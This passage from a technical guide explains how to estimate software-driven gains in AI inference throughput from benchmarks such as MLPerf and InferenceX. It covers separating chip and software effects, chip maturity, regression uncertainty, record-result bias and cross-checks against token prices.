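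| Interactivity | Tokens per second per user, and the wait for the first token | At least 12.5; at most 2 seconds |
| Accuracy | The test and the score relative to 16 bits | At least 99% |
| Number of chips | All chips, including those used only for prefill | 8 |

Interactivity needs particular care because SemiAnalysis reports it in two ways. The usual figure counts only the time after the first token, while the other also counts the wait before it. For a 444-token answer that arrives at 50 tokens per second after a 2-second wait, the first method gives 50 and the second gives 41. If a source switches from the first method to the second, the service will seem to have slowed by 18%.

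Two important fields in the example have gaps. If Nebius changed from 8-bit to 4-bit weights before the next round, the record would show a gain but not its cause, and a forecaster might expect the gain to recur. The full MLPerf submission may supply the missing details. InferenceX stores the number format, the software version and whether speculative decoding and disaggregation were used with every result, which is another reason to build the main series from its data.

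## Separating software gains from hardware changes

In an invented example, serving software improves 1.5× a year for two years, and after the first year a chip three times as fast replaces the old one. Throughput per chip rises 1.5 × 3 × 1.5 = 6.75-fold. A line from the first result to the last shows growth of 2.6× a year. Someone who credited all of that growth to software would expect about a 17.5-fold software gain over the next three years instead of 3.4-fold. A least-squares line through monthly results gives an even higher rate, about 3.3× a year, because a jump in the middle of a series steepens the line more than the same growth spread evenly.

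### Intercepts and chained indices

The simplest remedy is to compare results only on the same chip. Each chip then gives a separate estimate of software growth, but often from only two or three dates. To combine several chips in one fit, the forecaster can give each chip its own intercept:

log throughput = *a*(chip) + *g* × date

Here *g* is the growth rate of software, for which the fit uses the same value on every chip, and *a* is a separate constant for each chip that accounts for its hardware advantage. In the example, the fit would give software growth of 1.5× a year and a gap of 3× between the chips. Only chips with results from at least two dates help estimate *g*. An eight-chip server and a 72-chip rack need separate constants even if they contain the same chip, because the links between the chips differ.

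A chained index measures growth on the old chip up to a date when both chips have been tested, measures growth on the new chip after that date, and multiplies the two. Statistical agencies build price indices similarly when one product replaces another. The result can depend heavily on the date of the switch. Suppose the new chip's software is immature at launch, so the chip is at first only twice as fast as the old one. An index that switches at launch will include the new chip's later software gains, but one that switches later will omit any gains made before the switch.

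| Tokens per second per chip (invented) | Start | After one year | After two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old chip | 100 | 150 | 225 |
| New chip | | 300 | 675 |

Switching chips after one year gives a software gain of 1.5 × 2.25 = 3.4×, or 1.8× a year, and a chip gain of 2×. Switching after two years gives a software gain of 2.25×, or 1.5× a year, and a chip gain of 3×. Either pair multiplies to 6.75×, so the total is correct as long as both gains come from the same switch date. Combining the 3.4× software gain with the 3× chip gain would overstate the total as 10×.

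The formula for effective inference compute uses each chip's capacity with base-year software. Nobody can measure this for a chip that came out later, because it never ran that software, but the switch also lets us estimate it. Dividing the new chip's final 675 tokens per second by the software gain gives 200 or 300 tokens per second, depending on the date of the switch.

Measured performance ratios between chips vary with the test as well as the date. In MLPerf version 5.1, GB300 racks had up to 1.4 times the DeepSeek-R1 throughput of GB200 racks, according to GamesBeat's *Nvidia Blackwell Ultra sets reasoning records in MLPerf debut*. In the version 6.1 results for GPT-OSS 120B, listed in NVIDIA's *Data Center Deep Learning Product Performance Hub*, the GB300 leads by 31% in the offline scenario, where the cloud company CoreWeave submitted both results, but by only 7% in the interactive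 scenario, where NVIDIA submitted both.

Tuning effort also differs between chips. In the launch results of its AA-AgentPerf benchmark, Artificial Analysis used NVIDIA's configurations for the B300 and GB300 but built its own for the H200 and AMD's MI355X. If NVIDIA's engineers tuned more thoroughly, the intercepts for the B300 and GB300 partly reflect better software tuning.

### Gains on the same chip

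NVIDIA compared its GB300 racks' results in MLPerf versions 5.1 (September 2025) and 6.0 (April 2026). The figures below are throughput per chip, which NVIDIA calculated by dividing total throughput by the number of chips. Throughput per chip is not a primary MLPerf metric.

| Test on the GB300 | Version 5.1, tokens per second per chip | Version 6.0, tokens per second per chip | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
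| DeepSeek-R1, server | 2,907 | 8,064 | 2.77× |
| DeepSeek-R1, offline | 5,842 | 9,821 | 1.68× |
| Llama 3.1 405B, server | 170 | 259 | 1.52× |
| Llama 3.1 405B, offline | 224 | 271 | 1.21× |

If these rates continued for a year, software gains on this one chip would range from about 1.4× to 6×. The gains are larger in the server scenario than in the offline one. They are also larger for DeepSeek-R1, a mixture-of-experts model that had just joined the benchmark, than for Llama, which uses all its parameters for every token.

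Other companies report smaller gains between the same two rounds. Lambda, a cloud company, claims 9% more throughput from software alone for Llama 3.1 8B on eight B200 chips. Intel claims up to 18% on its Arc Pro B60 workstation chip, according to The Decoder's *Nvidia sets new MLPerf records with 288 GPUs*. The same article reports AMD's headline figure, a 3.1× rise on Llama 2 70B, but that compares the MI355X with the older MI325X, so it belongs in the hardware factor, unlike NVIDIA's similar-sized 2.77×.

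InferenceX results come at shorter intervals. A summary of *InferenceX v2* on the industry forum SemiWiki reports a gain of 20% or more in about a month for disaggregated serving on the GB200. TechBriefly's *Nvidia reports 50x throughput gain for Blackwell Ultra in agentic AI push* (February 2026) relayed NVIDIA's statement that throughput per chip had doubled at some interactivity levels since the previous October. NVIDIA has also claimed a gain of up to 5× in four months for low-latency serving on the GB200.

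Converting these gains to annual rates would be misleading. A gain of 20% a month would compound to 9× a year, and 5× in four months would compound to 125×. The 5× is also a vendor's best case at the fast end of the serving frontier, so the gain at the speeds most users get could be far smaller.

The H100, H200, B200 and AMD chips in InferenceX had been on sale for different lengths of time when the benchmark began in late 2025. The H100 had been available for about three years and the H200 for more than a year, but AMD's MI355X for only months. Efficiency gains on the H100 therefore come mostly from software progress on a well-understood chip, while gains on the MI355X also come from engineers learning to use new hardware. A single growth rate fitted to all the chips would average mature software progress with this early learning.

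### What the 2.77× figure measures

NVIDIA's largest gain, 2.77×, comes from the server scenario, as does its version 5.1 baseline. The Decoder wrongly links the gain to disaggregated serving, wide expert parallelism and multi-token prediction, which would make it strong evidence for the techniques in the earlier sections. NVIDIA lists those features under DeepSeek-R1's interactive scenario, which was new in version 6.0 (MLCommons, 2026) and so has no earlier result to compare with.

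NVIDIA attributes the server and offline gains to faster kernels (the small programs that run each calculation on the chip), fewer kernels per token, and a more even division of prompts among chips. This list may be incomplete, but it suggests that ordinary engineering can raise throughput as much as a new serving technique, at least on a new chip.

The figure also depends on which version 6.0 system the forecaster picks. The cloud company Nebius achieved the 8,064 tokens per second per chip. NVIDIA's 288-chip system reached 5,400 in the same scenario and round, a gain of 1.86× over version 5.1. Both comparisons use the same chip, and the difference between them comes from tuning and system size.

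### Why gains slow as a chip ages

A new chip usually runs far below its potential. Engineers have to write kernels for its new instructions, adapt serving engines to its memory and links, and find faults that appear only under heavy load. Much of this work happens in the first months, when buyers are waiting for it, and each fix gives a one-time gain. The remaining gains shrink as throughput approaches the limits of the chip's memory and arithmetic.

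The GB300's results fit this pattern. MLCommons released version 6.1 on 16 September 2026, according to Hart (2026) in *AI Hardware Benchmarks That Beat Peak FLOPS*. That version included another 288-chip submission from NVIDIA.

| DeepSeek-R1 on the GB300, tokens per second per chip | Version 5.1 | Version 6.0, 288 chips | Version 6.1, 288 chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Server | 2,907 | 5,400 | 7,042 |
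| Offline | 5,842 | 8,661 | 9,393 |

The server gain fell from 1.86× between the first two rounds to 1.30× between the last two, and the offline gain fell from 1.48× to 1.08×. The second interval was slightly shorter, but not enough to explain the drop. Two intervals are very little evidence, and the version 5.1 system was smaller.

### Calendar date, launch date and age

If part of the gain comes from the chip's maturity, a forecaster would like to separate that part from general software progress, such as a better drafting method that speeds up every chip. A natural model has a term for each, with *m* as the growth from maturity:

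log throughput = *a*(chip) + *g* × date + *m* × age

But a chip's age is the date minus its launch date. Substituting that gives:

log throughput = [*a*(chip) − *m* × launch date] + (*g* + *m*) × date

Each chip's launch date is fixed, so everything in the square brackets is a constant, and the data determine only the sum *g* + *m*. If throughput doubles every year on every chip, general progress could be 2× a year with no maturity effect, 1.5× with a maturity effect of 1.33×, or absent with a maturity effect of 2×. These explanations fit the data equally well, and testing more chips or testing more often wouldn't distinguish them. Demographers have the same problem when they try to separate the effects of age, year of birth and calendar year.

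General progress and maturity gains need to be separated because general progress carries over to the next chip, while maturity gains start again with each launch. Suppose a new chip improves 2× in its first year, of which 1.2× is general progress and 1.67× is maturity that ends after that year. Extrapolating 2× per year over three years gives 8×, but the correct figure is 1.2³ × 1.67, or 2.9×.

Comparing chips of different ages over the same period shows how much more the newer chip gained from maturity. If a new chip gains 2× in a year while an old one gains 1.2×, and general progress helps both equally, then the new chip's gain factor from maturity is 1.67 times the old chip's. The comparison doesn't determine either chip's maturity gain separately, because the old chip's 1.2× might be all general progress or might include some late maturity gain.

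Splitting the 1.2× requires another assumption. A reasonable one is that maturity gains are close to zero once a chip reaches a certain age, perhaps two or three years, so any growth on older chips is general progress. The forecaster should try several cut-off ages, because the data don't show which is right. A weaker assumption, that neither effect is ever negative, gives only a range. For example, if efficiency grows 2× a year on every chip, general progress is between 1× and 2× a year.

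### What late gains on old chips can reveal

Under the cut-off assumption, general software progress is best measured on an old chip. Efficiency growth on that chip could still understate general progress, because engineers may have neglected it for newer chips and some new techniques need hardware that old chips lack. It could also overstate general progress if one company finally tunes its software for a chip on which others had run models inefficiently.

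Between MLPerf versions 6.0 and 6.1, the best DeepSeek-R1 result on an eight-chip B200 server rose 9% in the server scenario and less than 1% offline. The 288-chip GB300 system gained 30% and 8% over the same period. The B200 is the older chip, so its smaller gains are consistent with a maturity effect, but the B200 results came from two different companies, Nebius and CoreWeave, and a single server may offer less room for tuning than the GB300's four linked racks.

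Software can also still bring large gains on older chips at the single-user end of the frontier. The TileRT engine appeared on InferenceX in August 2026, well over a year after the B200's launch. With 8,000-token prompts, it served a single user on B200s three times as fast as the best conventional result at the same 8-bit precision, which came from the newer B300.

That gain hardly changes the throughput trend. Each TileRT decode server handles one request at a time, according to SemiAnalysis. TileRT processed about 160 tokens per second per chip, counting input and output, while a conventional GB300 set-up processed about 240 and still gave each user 154 output tokens per second. Engineers also have to compile TileRT separately for each model design, and InferenceX had already dropped GLM-5.1 from its main tests. A series on an old chip can therefore end before anyone finds out whether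 a late gain spreads to ordinary serving.

### Gains that need both software and hardware

Some gains depend on both software and hardware, so they cannot be cleanly assigned to either. Hopper chips such as the H100 and H200 can store 4-bit weights but do their arithmetic at 8 bits or more, while Blackwell chips such as the B200 can calculate directly in 4 bits. Changing the serving software to 4 bits therefore helps Blackwell more. The invented figures below illustrate the problem.

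| Tokens per second per chip (invented) | 8-bit serving | 4-bit serving |
|---|---|---|
| Older chip | 100 | 130 |
| Newer chip | 200 | 360 |

Going from the older chip at 8 bits to the newer one at 4 bits raises throughput 3.6×. The software change alone, from 8 to 4 bits, gives 1.3× on the older chip, and the hardware change alone gives 2× at 8 bits. Multiplying these gives 2.6×, so the remaining factor of 1.4 requires both changes.

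The effective-compute formula still works here if the forecaster keeps the chips separate. With 8-bit serving as the base-year software, the older chip has a capacity of 100 and a serving multiplier of 1.3, and the newer chip has a capacity of 200 and a multiplier of 1.8. Multiplying the 4-bit chip ratio of 2.8× by the newer chip's software gain of 1.8× gives 5×, which is too high because it counts the joint gain twice.

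Estimating a single software factor for both chips requires a rule for dividing the joint gain between software and hardware. The geometric mean of the two possible software gains is 1.5×, and the same rule gives 2.4× for hardware. This rule treats software and hardware equally, but it is a convention that no benchmark could prove right.

A well-known result for disaggregated serving also mixes software and hardware changes. NVIDIA credited the technique with nearly 50% more throughput per chip in MLPerf version 5.1, but it compared a GB200 rack that used disaggregation with a B200 server that did not. The rack connects far more chips with fast links, and each of its chips has slightly more memory. Separating the effects would also require testing the rack without disaggregation and the server with it.

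Later results give a rough idea of the rack's effect, at least at low speeds. In version 6.1, CoreWeave submitted GB200 racks and B200 servers for the same models. The rack produced 11% more tokens per chip on GPT-OSS 120B in the server scenario and about 1% fewer on Llama 2 70B. If the rack alone raised output by 11%, disaggregation would account for a gain of about 35% per chip, instead of the full 50% if the rack had no effect.

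These estimates are uncertain because NVIDIA's table doesn't show which of the systems used disaggregation, and fast links matter more at higher speeds and for larger models. SemiAnalysis' *Kimi K3 2.8T · Chip comparison* reports that at 72 tokens per second per user, a GB300 rack produced 4.7 times as many tokens per chip as a B200 on coding-agent traffic, but the chip, rack and software all differ in that comparison also. Since earlier simulations also found that disaggregation works better with more chips on fast links, much of the 50% may come from the two together. Leaving the 50% out of a software trend would be safer than counting all of it.

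### Epoch AI's Inference Performance Index

A forecaster can also estimate the hardware factor by calculation, without relying on a particular software version. Li (2026), in *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance*, introduced Epoch AI's Inference Performance Index, which compares chips by their memory and links as well as their arithmetic speed. Epoch AI built the index because inference gains can be much larger than gains in raw arithmetic (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, *The Epoch Brief*, 2026). The index appeared on 9 November 2026 and uses the GB300 as its unit, according to Nexithon Technologies' *Inference Benchmarks Are Incomparable. Goodput Is the Fix* (2026).

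The Russian technology site iXBT describes an index that estimates how many requests a chip can serve at once on an agent workload (*Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза*, 2026). Each request has 262,000 tokens already in the cache and about 1,000 new ones. The index's inputs are arithmetic speed, memory capacity, memory bandwidth, the speed of links between chips and support for low-precision arithmetic. On this measure a GB300 is worth eight H200s, although its lead in peak 8-bit arithmetic is far smaller.

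A simple calculation based only on memory capacity shows how the ratio can get so large, though it is much cruder than the index. With Kimi K2.6, a cache of 262,000 tokens takes up about 9 gigabytes. A server with eight H200s has 1,128 gigabytes of memory, and a rack of 72 GB300s has about 20,700. The server and the rack each need only one copy of the weights.

| System | Weights | Memory left for caches, per chip | Requests per chip |
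|---|---|---|---|
| H200 server | 8-bit, 1,000 GB | 16 GB | 1.8 |
| H200 server | 4-bit, 500 GB | 79 GB | 8.6 |
| GB300 rack | 4-bit, 500 GB | 281 GB | 31 |

A GB300 has about twice the memory of an H200, but room for 3.6 times as many requests if both use 4-bit weights, and nearly 18 times as many if the H200 uses 8-bit weights. The ratio of request capacity depends on model size, context length and number format. The index already counts 4-bit arithmetic as hardware, so a forecaster who adopts it would double-count that gain by adding it separately.

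The index doesn't account for software maturity. When Epoch AI checked it against Kimi K3, the GB300's measured throughput was about half the modelled value. That is a serious error for an absolute forecast, so estimates of real output based on the index need to be scaled down.

The error affects comparisons between chips only if its relative size differs from chip to chip. If the H200 also reached half its modelled value, the 8× ratio would hold, but if years of tuning had brought it to 70%, the real ratio would be 8 × 0.5 / 0.7, or 5.7×. A check on one chip can't distinguish these cases.

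The shortfall also affects how to combine the index with software growth. If better software raised the GB300 from 50% to 70% of its modelled value, throughput would rise 1.4×. Multiplying the full modelled value by 1.4 would put the chip at 140% of that value, so the forecaster should apply software gains to measured throughput instead. A technique outside the model could still raise a chip above its modelled value, so software gains could exceed the remaining factor of two.

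Epoch AI projects that NVIDIA's next-generation VR200, the chip in its Vera Rubin racks, will be worth about 2.2 GB300s. NVIDIA's preview submissions to MLPerf version 6.1 are broadly consistent with this. On DeepSeek-R1, the VR200 produced 1.7 times as many tokens per chip as the GB300 in the offline scenario, 2.3 times in the server scenario and 2.5 times in the interactive one. MLPerf's prompts are much shorter than the index's, though, so the agreement may be partly luck. The VR200's software was also new, so the chip's lead could grow as the software matures.

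NVIDIA's ratios for agent workloads are far higher. On SemiAnalysis' AgentX benchmark, NVIDIA claims that the GB300 delivers up to 15 times the H200's throughput per megawatt for DeepSeek V4 Pro and up to 80 times for Kimi K3. At 4 bits, Kimi K3's 2.8 trillion parameters need 1,400 gigabytes of memory, more than an eight-chip H200 server has, which may explain much of the gap between the two models. NVIDIA also claims that Vera Rubin delivers up to 30 times the GB300's throughput per megawatt at 160 tokens per second per user. These ratios are best cases per unit of power, at speeds NVIDIA chose, so they can't replace a per-chip ratio at the speeds most users get.

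## Fitting the trend and stating its uncertainty

A typical data set covers several chips and models, each with results from only a few dates. A regression can combine these results into one estimate of software growth. Estimating its uncertainty takes more care, because benchmark results differ for many reasons besides better software.

### The basic regression

The model in the last section gave each chip its own constant. It needs another term once the data cover several models, because a large model produces fewer tokens per second than a small one:

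log throughput = *a*(chip) + *w*(model and workload) + *g* × date + error

Throughput here is output tokens per second per chip at one chosen interactivity. The new term *w* reflects how demanding the model and workload are, while *a* and *g* keep their earlier meanings. The error is whatever these terms leave unexplained. A least-squares fit picks the constants and the slope that minimize the sum of the squared errors.

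With natural logarithms and dates in years, a slope of *g* means a yearly growth factor of *e* to the power *g*. A slope of 0.405 means 1.5× a year, and a slope of 0.693 means 2×. Errors convert the same way, so an error of 0.02 is about 2%, and an error of 0.3 puts a result 35% above the line.

This model assumes that one chip outperforms another by the same factor on every AI model. NVIDIA claims that the GB300 outperforms the H200 by up to 15× on one model and 80× on another, which suggests that the factor varies. Fitting a separate constant for each combination of chip, model and workload removes the assumption, but then a combination tested on only one date contributes nothing to the growth estimate. This can leave much of the data unused because benchmarks drop models quickly. SemiAnalysis's API reference already lists Kimi K3 and DeepSeek V4 Pro as deprecated, though both came out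 in 2026.

Each combination should contribute one value per date. InferenceX may test dozens of configurations in a single run, and entering each as a separate point would make the data look far more informative than they are. Interpolating to a single value, as the charts in SemiAnalysis' *Historical Trends* do, avoids this.

### How much results vary, and why

Repeating the same test usually gives nearly the same answer. *Calculating Watt-hours per query from InferenceMAX results*, by the GitHub user asb, gives figures from InferenceX runs on 15 and 21 December 2025. Ten GB200 configurations appear in both runs, with the same number of chips and requests. NVIDIA's benchmark data include two H200 configurations tested on both 14 February and 23 March 2026. The table compares these repeats with larger differences that have other causes.

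| What changed | Test | Difference |
|---|---|---|
| Six days passed | Ten GB200 configurations, DeepSeek-R1 | Speed per user differed by under 2% in eight, and by 4% and 9% in the others |
| Five weeks passed | Two H200 configurations, DeepSeek-R1 | Throughput rose 2% in one and fell 0.5% in the other |
| Serving engine | B200 server, DeepSeek-R1 at 8 bits, four requests at once | Speed per user was 66% higher with SGLang than with TensorRT-LLM |
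| Submitter | GB300, DeepSeek-R1, MLPerf 6.0 server scenario | Throughput per chip was 49% higher for Nebius than for NVIDIA |
| Serving software | B300, DeepSeek V4 Pro, over less than a week | Results improved 3× |

The December figures imply a typical error of about 0.02 per run. NVIDIA's *Multi-Run Confidence Reporting* attributes this kind of variation to changing clock speeds, background tasks, network conditions and how a server schedules requests. A forecaster can measure it from repeated runs. Vultr's *Multi-Run Statistical Analysis* uses five runs per model on AMD's MI325X to calculate 95% intervals. InferenceX stores the software image and a fingerprint of the test recipe with each result, so a forecaster can look for reruns in which neither changed. Such reruns are probably rare, since SemiAnalysis mainly reruns a test when something has changed.

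All ten GB200 configurations were faster in the second December run. If the differences had been independent, the chance of that would have been about one in a thousand. But a software update or a change in the cluster probably affected all ten, so the differences aren't ten independent measurements.

Repeat runs reveal only a small part of the uncertainty. The choice of serving engine alone can matter more than a year of software progress, and its effect is hard to predict. On an H200 server with 64 requests at once, SGLang was only 5% faster per user than TensorRT-LLM. Tuning within one engine also matters. In NVIDIA's data for 23 March, two H200 configurations with 1,024 requests at once produced 1,579 and 2,316 tokens per second per chip, but the second gave each user 23% fewer tokens per second. A forecaster who ignored interactivity would record the difference as a 47% gain.

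Submitters differ in tuning effort as well as hardware set-up. For the GB300 on DeepSeek-R1's server scenario, CoreWeave reports a 2× gain between MLPerf versions 5.1 and 6.0, NVIDIA (2026) credits Nebius with 2.7×, and NVIDIA's own submissions gained 1.86×. Over a full year, those rates would compound to about 3.3×, 5.7× and 2.9×.

The forecaster wants to measure software changes, but other changes often arrive with them. SemiAnalysis found that DeepSeek V4 Pro's throughput on AMD's MI355X rose more than 100-fold within 26 days of the model's release. In that time, engineers replaced much of the slow fallback code that the first version relied on and switched the expert weights from 8 bits to 4. The test also changed. Later runs allowed up to 1,024 requests at once, which extended the frontier into a high-throughput range that earlier runs had not covered. Comparing the highest throughput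 in each run would count this wider test range as software progress.

Selective reporting is the hardest source of error to measure. SemiAnalysis loads only successful runs into its database, and companies choose which results to submit to MLPerf and which periods to advertise. NVIDIA, for example, advertised a two-month period in which it says the cost of GPT-OSS 120B tokens fell 5× at 100 tokens per second per user.

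### Why record results overstate growth

Many published series show only the best result so far. Such a series can't fall, and it can rise even when software doesn't improve.

Suppose software stays the same for two years, and one company submits a result each quarter with a random error of 0.3. Each submission is another chance to beat the record through luck or better tuning. By the eighth quarter, the record would typically be about 1.5 times the first result. A line fitted to the expected records would show growth of about 1.24× a year.

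The number of submissions matters for the same reason. With errors of the same size, the best of ten results would typically be about 1.3 times as high as the best of two. If a benchmark attracts more submissions over time, its records will therefore rise faster than the software improves. The 49% gap between Nebius and NVIDIA suggests that errors of this size are realistic.

Part of the rise in record results can still be useful progress, because other providers can adopt a well-tuned configuration once it is published. But the world's total output depends on what typical providers achieve. A forecaster can fit the median result, or follow one submitter on the same system, and keep the record as a separate series. Benchmarks that rerun old configurations are especially helpful because they can also show when software has got worse, as Tom's Hardware's *InferenceMAX AI benchmark tests software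 stacks, efficiency, and TCO* notes.

InferenceX's frontiers have a milder form of this bias, since testing more configurations can raise the frontier without any change in the software.

### How uncertain a fitted slope is

The following example uses invented data. A forecaster has eight quarterly results for one chip and model, the scatter around the fitted line is 0.3, and the slope is 0.693, or 2× a year. The standard error of the slope is:

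standard error = size of the errors / √(sum of squared distances of the dates from their average)

The dates run from 0 to 1.75 years, so the slope's standard error is 0.3 / √2.625 = 0.185. With eight points and two fitted numbers (the constant and the slope), a 95% interval extends 2.45 standard errors, or 0.453, either way. Converting 0.693 ± 0.453 back to yearly factors gives 1.3–3.1×.

If throughput kept doubling every year, it would grow 8× in three more years. The error in the slope compounds over the same period to a factor of *e*^(3 × 0.453), or about 3.9, in either direction, so the projected gain ranges from about 2× to 31×.

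| Invented data, with errors of 0.3 and growth of 2× a year | 95% interval for yearly growth | Uncertainty after three years |
|---|---|---|
| 8 quarterly points, independent errors | 1.3–3.1× | Factor of 3.9 either way |
| 8 quarterly points, each error correlated 0.5 with the last | 1.1–3.6× | Factor of 5.8 either way |
| 22 monthly points over the same period, independent errors | 1.6–2.6× | Factor of 2.1 either way |
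| 8 half-yearly points, independent errors | 1.6–2.5× | Factor of 2.0 either way |

Correlated errors widen the interval because several high or low results in a row can look like a trend. Such errors are likely in serving data because a poorly tuned configuration may stay in use for months, and every result from it will be low until someone fixes it.

The fitted line also follows part of this drift, which makes the remaining scatter look smaller. In the correlated example, the true errors are 0.3, but the scatter around the line would typically be about 0.24. An ordinary regression would give too narrow an interval because it assumes that the errors are independent and also underestimates their size.

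Monthly testing seems to help as much as doubling the length of the series, but only if the monthly errors are independent. Rerunning a badly tuned configuration every month mostly repeats the same error. A longer series is more valuable because it gives configurations and submitters time to change.

### What the public data allow

The dated figures in SemiAnalysis' InferenceX articles don't support a meaningful regression. The clearest pair is for DeepSeek V4 Pro on the B200 with the vLLM engine. At 50 tokens per second per user, throughput rose from about 300,000 to nearly 500,000 tokens per second per megawatt between late April and 5 June 2026. SemiAnalysis attributes the whole gain to software, since the power allotted to each chip did not change. A line fits any two points exactly, which leaves no scatter from which to estimate an error. A proper fit would need the dated rows in the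 InferenceX database.

MLPerf provides one more data point than that. The next table shows a line fitted to NVIDIA's own DeepSeek-R1 submissions on the GB300, which the last section used to show that gains were slowing.

| Scenario, tokens per second per chip | September 2025 | April 2026 | September 2026 | Fitted yearly growth | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Server | 2,907 | 5,400 | 7,042 | 2.45× | 0.5–11× |
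| Offline | 5,842 | 8,661 | 9,393 | 1.63× | 0.3–9× |

The points lie within about 8% of their lines. The intervals are still very wide because fitting a line to three points leaves only one degree of freedom for estimating the error. Even these intervals don't account for known problems, including the smaller system used for the September 2025 results.

### Four possible shapes of growth

The regression assumes that throughput grows by the same factor every year, which is a reasonable starting point when many small improvements arrive regularly. A long series would support this assumption if the growth factor were about the same in its early and late halves and the residuals showed no curvature.

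Throughput may instead level off as engineers run out of improvements for a chip and model:

log throughput = ceiling − gap × *e*^(−*k* × date)

Here the gap is the initial distance from the ceiling, and *k* determines how quickly that distance shrinks. Gains that shrink from year to year on several chips, while tuning effort stays steady, would favour this curve. The forecaster can estimate the ceiling from the data or take it from a physical calculation like Epoch AI's.

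The forecast for the GB300's offline throughput depends heavily on the choice of curve. A curve that levels off fits all three results exactly, with a ceiling of about 9,850 tokens per second per chip, 5% above the latest result. Constant growth of 1.63× a year would raise throughput 4.3-fold over the next three years. Three results are too few to tell which forecast is better, because the levelling curve has three parameters and would fit almost any three results with slowing growth exactly.

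Growth can also come in steps:

log throughput = starting level + the gains from the techniques adopted so far

The InferenceX results for DeepSeek V4 Pro often improve in jumps. The B300's 3× rise came from a new kernel that handles many experts together and from splitting the model over four chips instead of eight. On the GB300, engineers made a large gain by spreading decode over more chips and assigning more chips to prefill. Flat stretches between jumps would favour a step curve if the tests were rerun during those stretches, especially if the jumps coincide with software releases and appear on several chips at once.

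A step curve describes the past well, but forecasting with it requires further assumptions. As an invented example, suppose new techniques arrive at random, two a year on average, and each raises throughput 1.4×. A year with two steps would raise throughput 1.96×. But any given year has a 14% chance of no steps and a 14% chance of four or more, which would raise throughput at least 3.8×. A short record may cover an unusually lucky or unlucky period, so the forecaster should also vary the assumed average number of steps per year.

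The remaining option, a mixed model, lets each combination of chip and model have its own growth rate but assumes that the rates cluster around a common average. It pulls uncertain estimates towards that average:

adjusted slope = average slope + weight × (own slope − average slope)

weight = spread² / (spread² + standard error²)

The spread measures how much the true slopes differ between combinations. Suppose the average slope is 1.6× a year and the spread is 0.3, with the spread and standard errors in log units. If a new chip's short series has a slope of 5× a year with a standard error of 0.8, that slope gets a weight of 0.12 and the adjusted estimate is 1.8× a year. With a standard error of 0.15, the weight would be 0.8 and the estimate 4.0× a year.

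Mixed models suit data sets with many combinations and only a few dates each, as in most of InferenceX. They work less well with only three or four combinations, because the forecaster can't tell how much the true slopes differ. They also assume that the combinations are comparable, so chips of very different ages may need separate averages. A forecaster can combine this approach with a levelling or step curve by giving each chip its own ceiling or adoption dates.

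### Testing the forecast

A regression can fit past results well and still forecast badly. The most direct test is to hide the latest months, fit the trend to the earlier data, and compare the forecast with what happened. The forecaster should hide whole months instead of random results, because results from the same run share many errors.

The comparison also needs a simple rival forecast, and the obvious one is no growth, which means throughput stays at its last known level. The forecasts in the table use the first two MLPerf rounds on the GB300 to predict the third.

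| Scenario, tokens per second per chip | Trend forecast | No-growth forecast | Actual, September 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Server | 8,400 | 5,400 | 7,042 |
| Offline | 11,500 | 8,661 | 9,393 |

In the server scenario, the trend forecast was 19% too high and the no-growth forecast was 23% too low, so the trend did slightly better. In the offline scenario, the trend forecast was 22% too high and the no-growth forecast only 8% too low. Two comparisons prove little, but the offline one shows that assuming a trend can make a forecast worse. A longer series would allow many such tests from different cut-off dates. Their results should be grouped by forecast length, because accuracy over five months is weak evidence of accuracy over three years.

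Changing the start date shows whether the result depends on an unusual early period. If the GB300 series began in April 2026 instead of September 2025, yearly growth would fall from 2.45× to 1.9× in the server scenario and from 1.63× to 1.2× offline. Series that begin on a model's release day are especially sensitive to the start date, as DeepSeek V4 Pro's 100-fold rise on AMD chips shows.

Dropping one chip or model at a time shows whether the estimate depends on a single series. AIwire (2025) reports that H100 throughput on Llama 2 70B rose 1.5× in a year, when the chip was already about three years old. Lambda's 9% software gain on the B200 with Llama 3.1 8B converts to about 1.16× a year. Averaging these with the GB300's 2.45× gives 1.6×. The average falls to 1.3× without the GB300 and rises to 1.9× without the B200, so the estimate needs more series.

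The forecaster should also repeat the fit at several levels of interactivity, because the gain can differ between them. SemiAnalysis compared serving costs on NVIDIA's newer Vera Rubin racks and on GB200 racks, first with 2025 software on the GB200 and then with July 2026 software. Dividing the first cost ratio by the second cancels out Vera Rubin and leaves the GB200's own gain over roughly a year. That gain was about 1.4× at low speeds and about 1.7× at 200 tokens per second per user. At 150 it was larger, probably between 2.7× and 5.3×, because Vera Rubin's cost advantage fell from near 8× with the older GB200 software to somewhere between 1.5× and 3× with the newer software.

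These figures are rough, and CoreWeave measured the 2025 results while SemiAnalysis measured the later ones. Most users get 10 to 60 tokens per second, so the gain of about 1.4× is the most relevant to a forecast of total output. A fit at 150 tokens per second would give a much faster growth rate.

Several symptoms suggest that a fit is unreliable:

- **The errors form a curve.** In both GB300 series, the middle point lies above the line and the end points lie below it, as they would if growth were slowing.
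- **A single jump provides most of the growth.** The forecaster should check whether the number format, the engine or the range of tests changed on that date.
- **The slope moves outside its stated interval** when the start date changes or one chip is dropped. The interval is then too narrow.
- **Newer chips have steeper slopes.** The trend probably includes gains from maturing software that will not recur on the same chip.
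- **The interval is much narrower than the spread between submitters.** The regression has probably treated related results as independent.
- **The forecast soon passes a physical limit.** A levelling curve, or a shorter forecast, would be more credible.
- **No growth predicts the hidden months better.** The data then don't support extending the trend, even if the slope is clearly positive over the whole period.

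## Checking the fit against prices and energy use

Benchmarks measure carefully tuned test systems, so a growth rate fitted to them may not match what commercial services achieve. Companies rarely publish the throughput of those services, but they do publish prices. In an analysis on the forum LessWrong that used prices from mid-2025, Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues argue that changes in price should be a good proxy for changes in efficiency if providers of open models compete. Measured energy use is another useful check because profit margins don't affect it.

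### What else moves a price

For one model on one type of chip, the price breaks down roughly as follows:

price per token = markup × hourly cost of the chip / (tokens per hour at full load × utilisation)

Utilisation is the share of the full output that the provider sells. Serving software mainly affects tokens per hour at full load, and the other three terms can change even when the software does not.

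Suppose a chip costs $3 an hour and produces 1,000 tokens per second at full load, and the provider sells half of that output at a 20% markup. A million tokens cost $2.00. If more customers arrive and utilisation rises to 75%, the provider can charge $1.33 at the same markup. If a rival then forces it to give up the markup, the price drops to $1.11. The price has fallen 1.8× with the same software on the same chip, which is more than the average of 1.6× a year for the three same-chip series in the last section.

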